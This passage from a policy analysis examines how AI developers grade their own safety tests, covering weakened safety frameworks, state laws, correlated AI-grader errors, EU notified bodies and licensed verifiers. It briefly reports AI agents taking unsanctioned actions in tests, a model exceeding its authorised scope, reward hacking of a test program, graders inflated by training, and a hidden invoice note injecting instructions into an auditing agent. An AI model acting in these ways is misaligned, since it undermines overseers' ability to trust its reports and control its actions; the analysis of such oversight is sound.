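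Karnofsky's account is valuable because he saw the pressure from inside a company that was grading itself. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since it justifies a decision the company had made. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible. The more a failing grade would hurt a company, the more reason it has to avoid giving itself one, so a strict pledge can make the company's own tests less trustworthy when they matter most. Weakening the pledge relieves the pressure, but then a bad result has fewer consequences. A company could avoid both problems by keeping the pledge and letting someone else judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has partly done this. Its framework now includes commitments to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.

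Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. The prediction has held up well for pause pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided theirs.

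A revision can also tighten the rules. Google's April 2026 revision added a set of levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, and it raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Some revisions are harder to classify. Watchorn and Frederiksen, who write for the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, object to changes Google made before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. An earlier version of Google's framework set the critical level for cyberattacks at a model cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025 Google replaced this definition with one based on additional expected harm at severe scale. It also introduced harder tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set, up from 6 for earlier models, and none of the 13 in the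 new set. Watchorn and Frederiksen argue that the model might have crossed the critical level under the old rules.

They may be right about the definition, but their complaint about the tests is weaker. Once a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the test has little room left to measure improvement, and a competent evaluator would replace it. Google said it had expected the old set to become inadequate, and it reported results on both sets. It could have removed most of the doubt by also judging the model against both definitions.

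xAI eventually changed its rules as well. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was measuring dishonesty with a modified version of MASK. A modified test may well be a better one, but a 50% limit on it no longer means quite what it meant on the original. Two months later the limit was gone. In its new framework, effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gave no numerical limit for either MASK or restricted questions. It wrote that the final decision would reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Under that rule, nobody could show from a published score alone that xAI had broken its word.

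### When the promise becomes law

xAI's framework was a voluntary promise when the company released Grok Code Fast 1. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can go to court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

xAI kept its 50% limit in the version it prepared for the new law. In that document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with SB 53 and adopted the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's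 or user's control. In August, xAI had focused on events with more than 100 deaths. The legislature had therefore settled one question that xAI used to decide for itself, but the tests and limits remained the company's choice.

If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in early 2026, the attorney general would have had a fairly simple case, because the company had published both the limit and the score. A dispute like the one over Deep Think would be harder, since a court would have to decide what counts as a material increase in performance.

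A court might never rule on Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could therefore drop the pledge without changing the document that California enforces. SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite the enforceable document if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

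So a company takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. That may help explain why xAI removed its numerical limits six months after the law took effect. The timing doesn't prove a link, and xAI may have rewritten its framework mainly with European rules in mind, since the June version borrows terms and procedures from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

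Neither law requires an independent evaluator to repeat the company's tests. In California the attorney general can act after a violation, but has to learn of it from the company's publications, an incident report or an employee. New York goes somewhat further. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and publish yearly reports, while the attorney general could sue over missing reports or false statements. That unit could become an outside check if it asks for test records and has staff who can interpret them, but if it only confirms that the documents exist, New York will also be relying on developers to report their own results accurately.

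Gallagher thinks $1 million is too little to deter companies of this size. She also doubts that audits alone would solve the problem. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because in her view Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Dean Ball, whom she cites on the other side, says it is arguably a strength that the law prescribes so little, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies subject to them should either.

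Many governments elsewhere require even less of developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on model developers to run evaluations. Where these governments dealt with the models themselves, they built capacity to observe them and imposed few duties on developers. Almost none of the official evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on their findings, even if they concluded that a developer had graded itself too generously.

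### When OpenAI failed its own model

OpenAI has acted on a bad result from its own tests even when that meant holding back a product. In late September 2026, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

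A developer's report that its own model failed a test deserves more weight than a report that it passed, because a company that wants to sell a model has an obvious motive to overlook a fault and little motive to invent one. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor advertisement, which counts against some critics' suspicion that developers exaggerate their models' dangers to make them seem powerful. The decision to hold the model back is therefore evidence against the claim in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, since at least one company ran a test that its own model could fail and acted on the result.

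Outsiders learn much less from the decision about how strict OpenAI is. Under the promise to release a model only if it complies with less than 5% of dangerous requests, a strict reviewer would reject a model that complied with 40% of them, and so would a lenient reviewer who quietly tolerated 15%. But only the lenient reviewer would approve a model at 7%. Outsiders would need to see how a company handles close calls to tell which kind of reviewer it has.

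OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues recount, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people during capability tests. A second incident could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to tougher regulation, so the company had a commercial reason to be cautious. It might decide differently after a year without incidents and with a competitor about to launch.

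This case cannot show how often companies pass models they should have failed. A shelved model makes the news, but outsiders can't distinguish a model that passed only because its reviewer was lenient from one that should have passed.

The evidence against the companies has the same problem, because it comes mostly from documents they chose to publish. No one has shown that any score in these cases was false. xAI published its 71.9%, and Google disclosed that its models had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Critics objected to how each company read its own rules or acted on its own numbers. But a falsified score in a company's documents would look like any other, and a test that the company ran but never mentioned wouldn't appear at all.

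## When the developer's own AI models do the grading

Even an auditor appointed by a regulator can report a wrong score in good faith if it uses the developer's model as its grader, as in the example of the 5% promise. A developer that grades with its own models runs the same risk.

### Why evaluators use AI graders

A simple program can mark a maths test with one right answer per question, but it can't easily mark a long piece of work by an AI agent or decide whether a reply to a dangerous request gave real help. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) compares this kind of grading to a doctoral examination in philosophy, where examiners apply general criteria to work with no single correct form. The grader has to read the output and judge it, and there is often far too much for people to read.

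According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its own AI agents in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Reading every flagged transcript, at five minutes each, would take more than 200 full-time reviewers.

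Epstein cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that AI graders favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the second bias, called self-preference, was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites evidence that self-preference persists even when the grading criteria are objective. It also describes a self-improving system whose proofs outscored those of a human-engineered rival when the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

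An outside evaluator can have a similar problem even when it isn't grading its own model's writing. For example, a company might use an AI agent to check invoices against orders, and a supplier might hide an instruction in a note telling the agent to ignore a discrepancy. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that the same note will tend to mislead the auditor's AI too if both AIs come from the same model family.

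### How often two graders miss the same fault

Suppose one grader misses a fault with probability pA and a second misses it with probability pB. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability pA × pB. If their misses are correlated, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + r × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Here r is the correlation between the two graders' misses. When both graders miss 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09, so the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09r.

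| Correlation (r) | Faults that both graders miss | Share of the first grader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

The last column shows how much a second grader adds. In every row, each grader is 90% accurate at finding faults, but at a correlation of 1 the second grader adds nothing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use similar reasoning to calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure follows from their assumptions and is not a measurement. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that any internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, which gives 5.9%. When they varied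 the two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any faults that the human auditors find through their own tests.

### Nine graders, about two votes

An evaluator might hope to solve the problem by adding more graders and taking a majority vote. A formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent graders that a panel of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

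*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent graders. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards from "roughly two" votes to get a correlation of 0.44. The difference hardly matters. With Kohli's figure of 0.391, two graders that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 4.5% of all faults.

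All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine graders with independent errors would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed on an answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel. But an evaluator often won't know in advance which model is best, so it can't always use that one instead.

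These figures may exaggerate the problem for safety tests. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. But shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in Kohli's main analysis, and the panel was again worth about two graders when choosing the better of two answers.

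*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe result from a different panel, in which ten openly available models were worth 3.51 independent graders. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between graders that differed only in the random seed used for training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. That is a reason to avoid graders that are close copies of each other. But differences in model family and prompt style didn't fully explain the shared errors, so a panel that looks diverse can still make many of the same mistakes.

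Evaluators also can't work out from pairwise correlations how many faults will get past a large panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model assumes that some faults fool every grader of a given kind. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, 4.6% of faults would escape however many graders the evaluator added. They credit Toeda with pointing out that the same two numbers fit a model in which faults vary in difficulty. In that model, only 0.94% of faults would escape nine graders. Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat 4.6% as an upper limit, and say that distinguishing the two explanations requires testing at least three graders on the same faults.

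### Training a model against its own grader

Errors that a model shares with its grader can grow when a developer trains the model on the grader's verdicts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and school maths questions. The model wrote several answers to each question and graded them without seeing the correct one. Training then made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou also checked whether the final answers exactly matched the correct ones, but hid this check from the grader and didn't use it in training.

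After two rounds, the share of answers the grader passed had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct had stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the pass rate didn't inflate this way, which is good evidence that training against the grader caused the problem.

Graders from other companies also accepted many of the wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed in the most favourable run, and 65% passed on average across three runs. An outside evaluator who replaced the developer's grader with one of these would still have reported a badly inflated score.

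Zhou made the model answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has less room for inflation. With reasoning switched on, the gap fell to around 0.1. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger Gemma model, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs. The experiment shows how a developer's grader could become unreliable, but it doesn't show that this has happened to a leading developer's safety tests.

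Inflation can also occur without training. Zhou had a model write 16 solutions to each programming problem in a set and let the grader choose one. The gap between the grader's verdict and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 for a single solution to 0.59 for the chosen one. The chosen solutions were hardly any better, passing 29% of hidden tests compared with 27%.

In Chen and colleagues' equation, an outside audit overstates a model's improvement by the increase in the bias of the developer's grader multiplied by the fraction of that bias the outside grader shares. If training leads the developer's grader to overrate the model by an extra 20 points, an outside grader that shares half of this bias would report 10 points of improvement that never happened. Fresh test questions wouldn't solve the problem, because the bias is in the grader. Measuring the shared fraction requires a reference whose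 errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that tests the answers or a panel of experts.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages. In its post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, it noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so Anthropic's models both did the work and rated it.

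Governments and the public may use the index to judge how close AI is to improving itself without human help, although it isn't a safety test. Anthropic adopted an outside standard, a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, but still controlled the records, the grader and the decision to publish.

The headline figure of 26% is sensitive to where the grader draws the line between "leads" and the level just below, where AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, so at least 64% was at the lower one. A slightly more generous grader that moved one in ten of those lower-level items up would have raised the headline figure to about 32%. It may also be hard to tell from Slack messages whether a human was closely directing a task or merely supervising it.

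The rise since February is harder to dismiss. A grader that was equally generous in both months probably wouldn't make a flat trend look like a jump from under 1% to 26%. But the comparison depends on Anthropic having graded both months the same way. Chen and colleagues warn that if the grader changes between rounds, the scores are no longer on the same scale.

Anthropic's interests don't clearly favour a high or a low number. A high one would advertise Claude and support the company's call for slower AI development, while a low one would reassure people who fear that AI is escaping human control. Self-preference could push the ratings up whatever the company wanted.

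Few checks on the ratings appear to have been published. Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions human re-scoring of a sample, an error rate or an outside review. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, and Ghaffary reports that it plans to give them access comparable to its employees', so they could re-score some of the records. The conflict of interest is clear, but until someone re-scores the records, there is no evidence that the procedure was broken or the 26% wrong.

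### Making the grading more independent

Using a grader from another vendor is the easiest improvement. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, it raises the share of missed faults that a second AI catches from 9.9% to 50.9%. Both figures again depend on assumptions, although Ghanem and Al-Bander based the second partly on Kohli's panel. The gain is worthwhile, but an evaluator shouldn't treat agreement between two vendors' models as two independent confirmations, because the wrong answers in Zhou's study fooled graders from three model families.

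How much freedom a grader has can matter more than who built it. Epstein tested this with 378 player actions from a simulated AI crisis, using Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as referees. Rerunning a referee changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a difficulty score from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the score itself. Switching between Claude and Gemini added only about 3 percentage points to these figures. Epstein didn't measure accuracy, however, and a tightly constrained grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

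Overall scores can also hide disagreement between graders. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have produced, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successes changed by only 8. An evaluator comparing two graders should therefore look at their verdicts on each item as well as their totals.

Zhou found a more effective remedy for questions with definite answers: make the grader write down its own answer before it considers the model's. A grader told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but making it commit to an answer first cut this to 1.2%. The method works only if the grader can solve the problem, and in the programming test it made the smallest grader slightly worse. It also requires an answer that the grader can match exactly, which rules out many safety questions, such as whether a reply gives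 a novice meaningful help with a weapon.

Deterministic checks avoid AI graders. A program can test whether code runs or whether an invoice matches an order, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Such a program has no self-preference, but it checks only what its author thought to check. Chen and colleagues describe a robot whose developers accepted changes only after they passed several tests. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. The test program counted an object as reached once the robot's arm touched an imaginary sphere around the object, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

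Such a program can also inherit errors from its data. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company whose software stopped reading any file at about 8 megabytes. Its records of larger files were authentic but incomplete, and rerunning the same check on those records would have given the same misleading result.

People can re-score a sample of the AI grader's work, as Chen and colleagues did. They used an AI assistant to record how studies of self-improving AI had tested their claims, then had a person independently repeat the work for 30 randomly chosen studies. The two sets of records differed in 177 places. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the AI, sided with the person in 174 of them. The AI's errors made the research look stronger than it was. It recorded that 66% of the sampled studies had tested their systems on tasks they hadn't used to select changes, but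 the corrected figure was 41%.

A sample can reveal a bias like this, but it easily misses rare failures. If an AI grader wrongly clears one dangerous output in every 100, a person who re-scores 100 random outputs has a 37% chance of finding none of these errors. Re-scoring 300 reduces that chance to 5%. A convincing answer can also fool people, and Zhou cites evidence that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the people who rate them.

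Anthropic's human reviewers receive about 50 transcripts each week, the ones its automated systems rank as most urgent. Reading these can expose false alarms, but to find out what the automated systems miss, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

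## Official certification without a fixed standard: notified bodies and licensed verifiers

An outsider who wants to re-score a sample of a developer's tests needs the authority to demand the records. The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies that authority over some AI systems. A notified body can ask for evidence, run its own tests and refuse a certificate, and a system that needs a certificate can't legally go on the EU market without one. But few kinds of system need one, and the technical standards that notified bodies would use to decide what to accept are late.

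### Which AI systems need a notified body

The Act's main product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, screen job applicants or perform a safety function in a medical device. Before putting such a system on the market, a company (the "provider") must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EU law calls this step conformity assessment. The provider may have developed the underlying model itself or built on another company's.

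The Act sets out two main procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. Under Annex VII, a notified body checks them instead. The procedure depends mainly on what the system is for, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting dates.

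| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other high-risk biometric system | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System for hiring, education, credit scoring or another listed use | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
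| System in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

So a company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own product, although Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of use may warrant an outside check. This is close to an honour system, except that the law sets the requirements and authorities can investigate after the sale. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it would have to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

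General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and Gemini, fall under a different part of the Act that gives notified bodies no role. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, sets out these rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category. Its provider must evaluate the model and can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. The code has its own rules on outside evaluators. A provider that uses neither the code nor a harmonised standard must justify its alternative to the Commission. No one certifies the model before release. A notified body examining a face-recognition system built on Gemini wouldn't test Gemini's ability to help with a cyberattack.

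### What the notified body examines

A provider can choose any notified body designated for its kind of system, and it normally pays the fee. It must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to try several at once. But it can still ask other companies which body is easiest to satisfy before it applies. The exception is biometric systems built for police, immigration or asylum authorities, for which a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

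Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first checks the provider's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, develops and tests its AI. It then examines the technical documentation for the particular system. It can get full access to the training and test data where its work requires this, and can ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance.

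A notified body therefore has more power than the invented one that certified a testing procedure without measuring the model, because it doesn't have to accept the developer's account. But it starts with the developer's file and is required to run its own tests only if the file doesn't satisfy it. A report of 8 failures in 194 tests, with six awkward cases already deleted, might not raise suspicion.

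If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If it doesn't, the notified body must refuse and give the provider detailed reasons. After certification, the notified body must carry out periodic audits, and the provider must tell it about changes that could affect compliance.

The national authority that supervises a notified body must investigate when it has good reason to think the body is failing in its duties, and it can suspend or withdraw the body's designation. It can also make the body withdraw certificates it should not have issued. If a member state fails to correct a body that no longer meets the requirements, the Commission can withdraw the designation. These sanctions give a notified body a reason to be careful, provided someone discovers its mistakes.

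The Omnibus introduced a different arrangement for some large technology companies. For example, if a company builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and it can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

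This takes the choice of assessor away from the provider, so a notified body gains little from a reputation for leniency. The arrangement still wouldn't get the top grade for independence in Ghanem and Al-Bander's rubric, because the provider pays. That seems too harsh, since a fee threatens independence mainly when the payer can choose another assessor, and this provider can't.

### The outsider arrives before the standard does

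The Act's requirements leave a lot to judgement. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no number, partly because no single number would suit both a face-recognition gate and a tumour detector. Harmonised standards are supposed to define such phrases in technical detail.

If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications. It must first have asked Europe's standards organisations for a standard, and the request must have failed in one of several ways, such as a missed deadline. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be ready within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

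The provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body if there is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification, even though the notified body then has no detailed criteria to apply. Once a standard exists and the provider has applied it in full, the provider can choose internal control instead.

A reasonable case for this design is that somebody has to interpret vague rules, and a specialist that sees many companies' systems is better at it than a company judging its own product. Precise rules leave less to interpret, but they don't ensure that a provider reports its evidence honestly.

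The standards were still late when the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, which postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delayed standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow appointment of national authorities. Most member states were already behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*.

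Certifiers are preparing anyway. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched an assessment for high-risk biometric systems that follows Annex VII, but only as a pilot, because it was still waiting to be designated. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* also reports that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same kinds of system in March. DEKRA hadn't announced a designation either. Accreditation recognises a company's competence, but the company can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state designates it.

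Under the Omnibus, a notified body that already assesses regulated products, such as medical devices, can also check their AI against the AI Act if its existing approval covered certain requirements, including independence. It must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but some will assess AI before anyone has fully reviewed their competence under the new law.

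No failed certification under the AI Act is on record, but this is not evidence of how reliable notified bodies will be, because no provider has to obtain a certificate under these rules before December 2027.

### No pass mark or no evidence

A certifier's verdict can be unreliable if the certifier has no fixed pass mark or no evidence beyond the developer's file. In the first case, it may measure a system accurately but have no rule for deciding whether the result is good enough. In the second, it may apply a clear rule to figures that are wrong.

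A pass mark needs more than a number. Suppose a standard required that a model comply with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and a notified body sent the model 200 of them. The maximum number of failures would depend on how the standard treated chance:

| What the body must establish | Most failures allowed in 200 |
|---|---|
| The true rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence | 4 |
| The measured rate is below 5% | 9 |
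| The data don't show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 5% | 15 |

The model with 14 failures (7%) would fail under the first two rules and pass under the last. All three rules could be described as "under 5%". A body that chose among them after seeing the result would have no fixed standard, even though the law contained a figure. The standard would also have to define what counts as a dangerous request and as compliance.

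The lack of good evidence is partly a technical problem. When the German certification company TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with the testing firm QuantPi, it wrote that few established procedures make AI test results usable for conformity assessment. TÜV SÜD sells such services, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. QuantPi's software attaches confidence limits to its measurements of a system's behaviour, which would help a notified body distinguish a real difference from luck, but not decide which limit to accept.

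AI laws elsewhere are often imprecise. In their August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding legal instruments that touched on general-purpose AI didn't define it. The definitions were mostly in strategies and guidance, where, they wrote, "precision carries the least consequence". An evaluator working under a law with no definition would have to decide what the law covers before asking what counts as a pass.

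### The breast implants that had a certificate

A certifier that has a standard can still miss fraud if it has too little evidence of its own, as happened with medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. By the time the French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

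The rule clearly required PIP to use the approved material. A laboratory could have detected that the company was using industrial silicone instead, and its purchase records might have revealed it. But PIP hid the silicone from inspectors, who announced their visits in advance, and its documents described the approved gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left damages largely to national law.

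French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland argued throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

PIP is a rare case in which all three complaints about self-grading apply. The manufacturer paid its certifier, which is a conflict of interest, the inspections were badly suited to detecting a deliberate substitution, and the verdict was wrong, as the silicone proved. The case doesn't show that the fee caused the failure. An inspector the manufacturer didn't pay could have missed the same fraud if they had also announced their visits and read the same documents.

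EU medical-device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and access to the provider's premises but doesn't mention unannounced visits. It is stricter than the rules that governed PIP in one respect, because a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. But this duty still depends on the body suspecting a problem. The 2017 ruling likewise required extra work from a body that had evidence of a problem, and a provider that falsifies its file carefully will try to leave no such evidence.

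AI systems would also be harder to check than implants, even with surprise visits. A chemist can take an implant off a shelf and identify the gel inside, but a model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the surrounding software and the version. The version that inspectors test may not be the one that customers use a month later.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already obtain an AI certificate, but it covers how they manage AI, not whether a particular AI system is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Certification companies audit organisations against it and certify those that conform. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification companies.

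This is a real standard, and an auditor can reasonably fail a company that has no process for assessing risks. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a developer decided to accept a model that complies with 40% of dangerous requests, recorded the decision and reviewed it every year, its management system might still conform to the standard. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't prove to a customer that the model was safe, because the auditor never tested that.

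Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence of how the company organises its work on AI, but not of whether a particular Claude model is below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It still has some value, because a thorough management audit should be able to find a failure like xAI's lack of a procedure linking breached thresholds to release decisions.

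BSI's services show that "certified" can mean many different things. It sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification for organisations and a separate certificate for managing the risks of a particular product. It also tests finished applications built on language models, measuring whether their answers are correct, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. Biometric Update notes that none of these replaces the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems.

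Unlike a management audit, BSI's testing service provides evidence about what the system does. But the customer receives an evaluation listing strengths and areas for improvement and decides whether the results are good enough. A buyer who also wanted a fixed pass mark would have to agree on it before BSI ran the test.

### The case for licensed verifiers

In the United States, the main proposal for official certification is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to assess AI systems. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, is a leading advocate of IVOs.

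Under this idea, elected officials decide what outcomes AI developers must achieve, for example how much risk is tolerable, and licensed verifiers work out how to test for those outcomes. In Fathom's version, joining is voluntary, and developers that pass gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients don't meet the government's standards. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose real penalties on a developer without having to drop it as a customer.

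Few legislators could design a good test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, and any test written into statute would soon be out of date. Verifiers could update their methods much faster and compete to find better ones. Freedman also argues that separate verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the political choices governments have to make. In principle, the scheme supplies both anchors, because the government sets the pass mark and the verifier gathers the evidence.

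In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition would have the opposite effect. Developers would choose their verifiers and would prefer quick, cheap ones that applied the minimum rules. A strict verifier would lose customers. He compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which he says stood to lose banks' business if they refused top ratings. He does not expect customers to correct the problem, because much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it, whereas the buyer of a building wants it to survive a fire.

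Licensed verification then depends on the threat to withdraw a verifier's licence. Scholl doubts that governments would punish verifiers hard enough, noting that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. A deeper problem is that verifiers are hard to judge by outcomes when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose strict verification left a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and lenient verification doubled it. After ten years, the lenient verifier would have about a 98% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the strict one, so a regulator that waited for disasters could hardly tell them apart.

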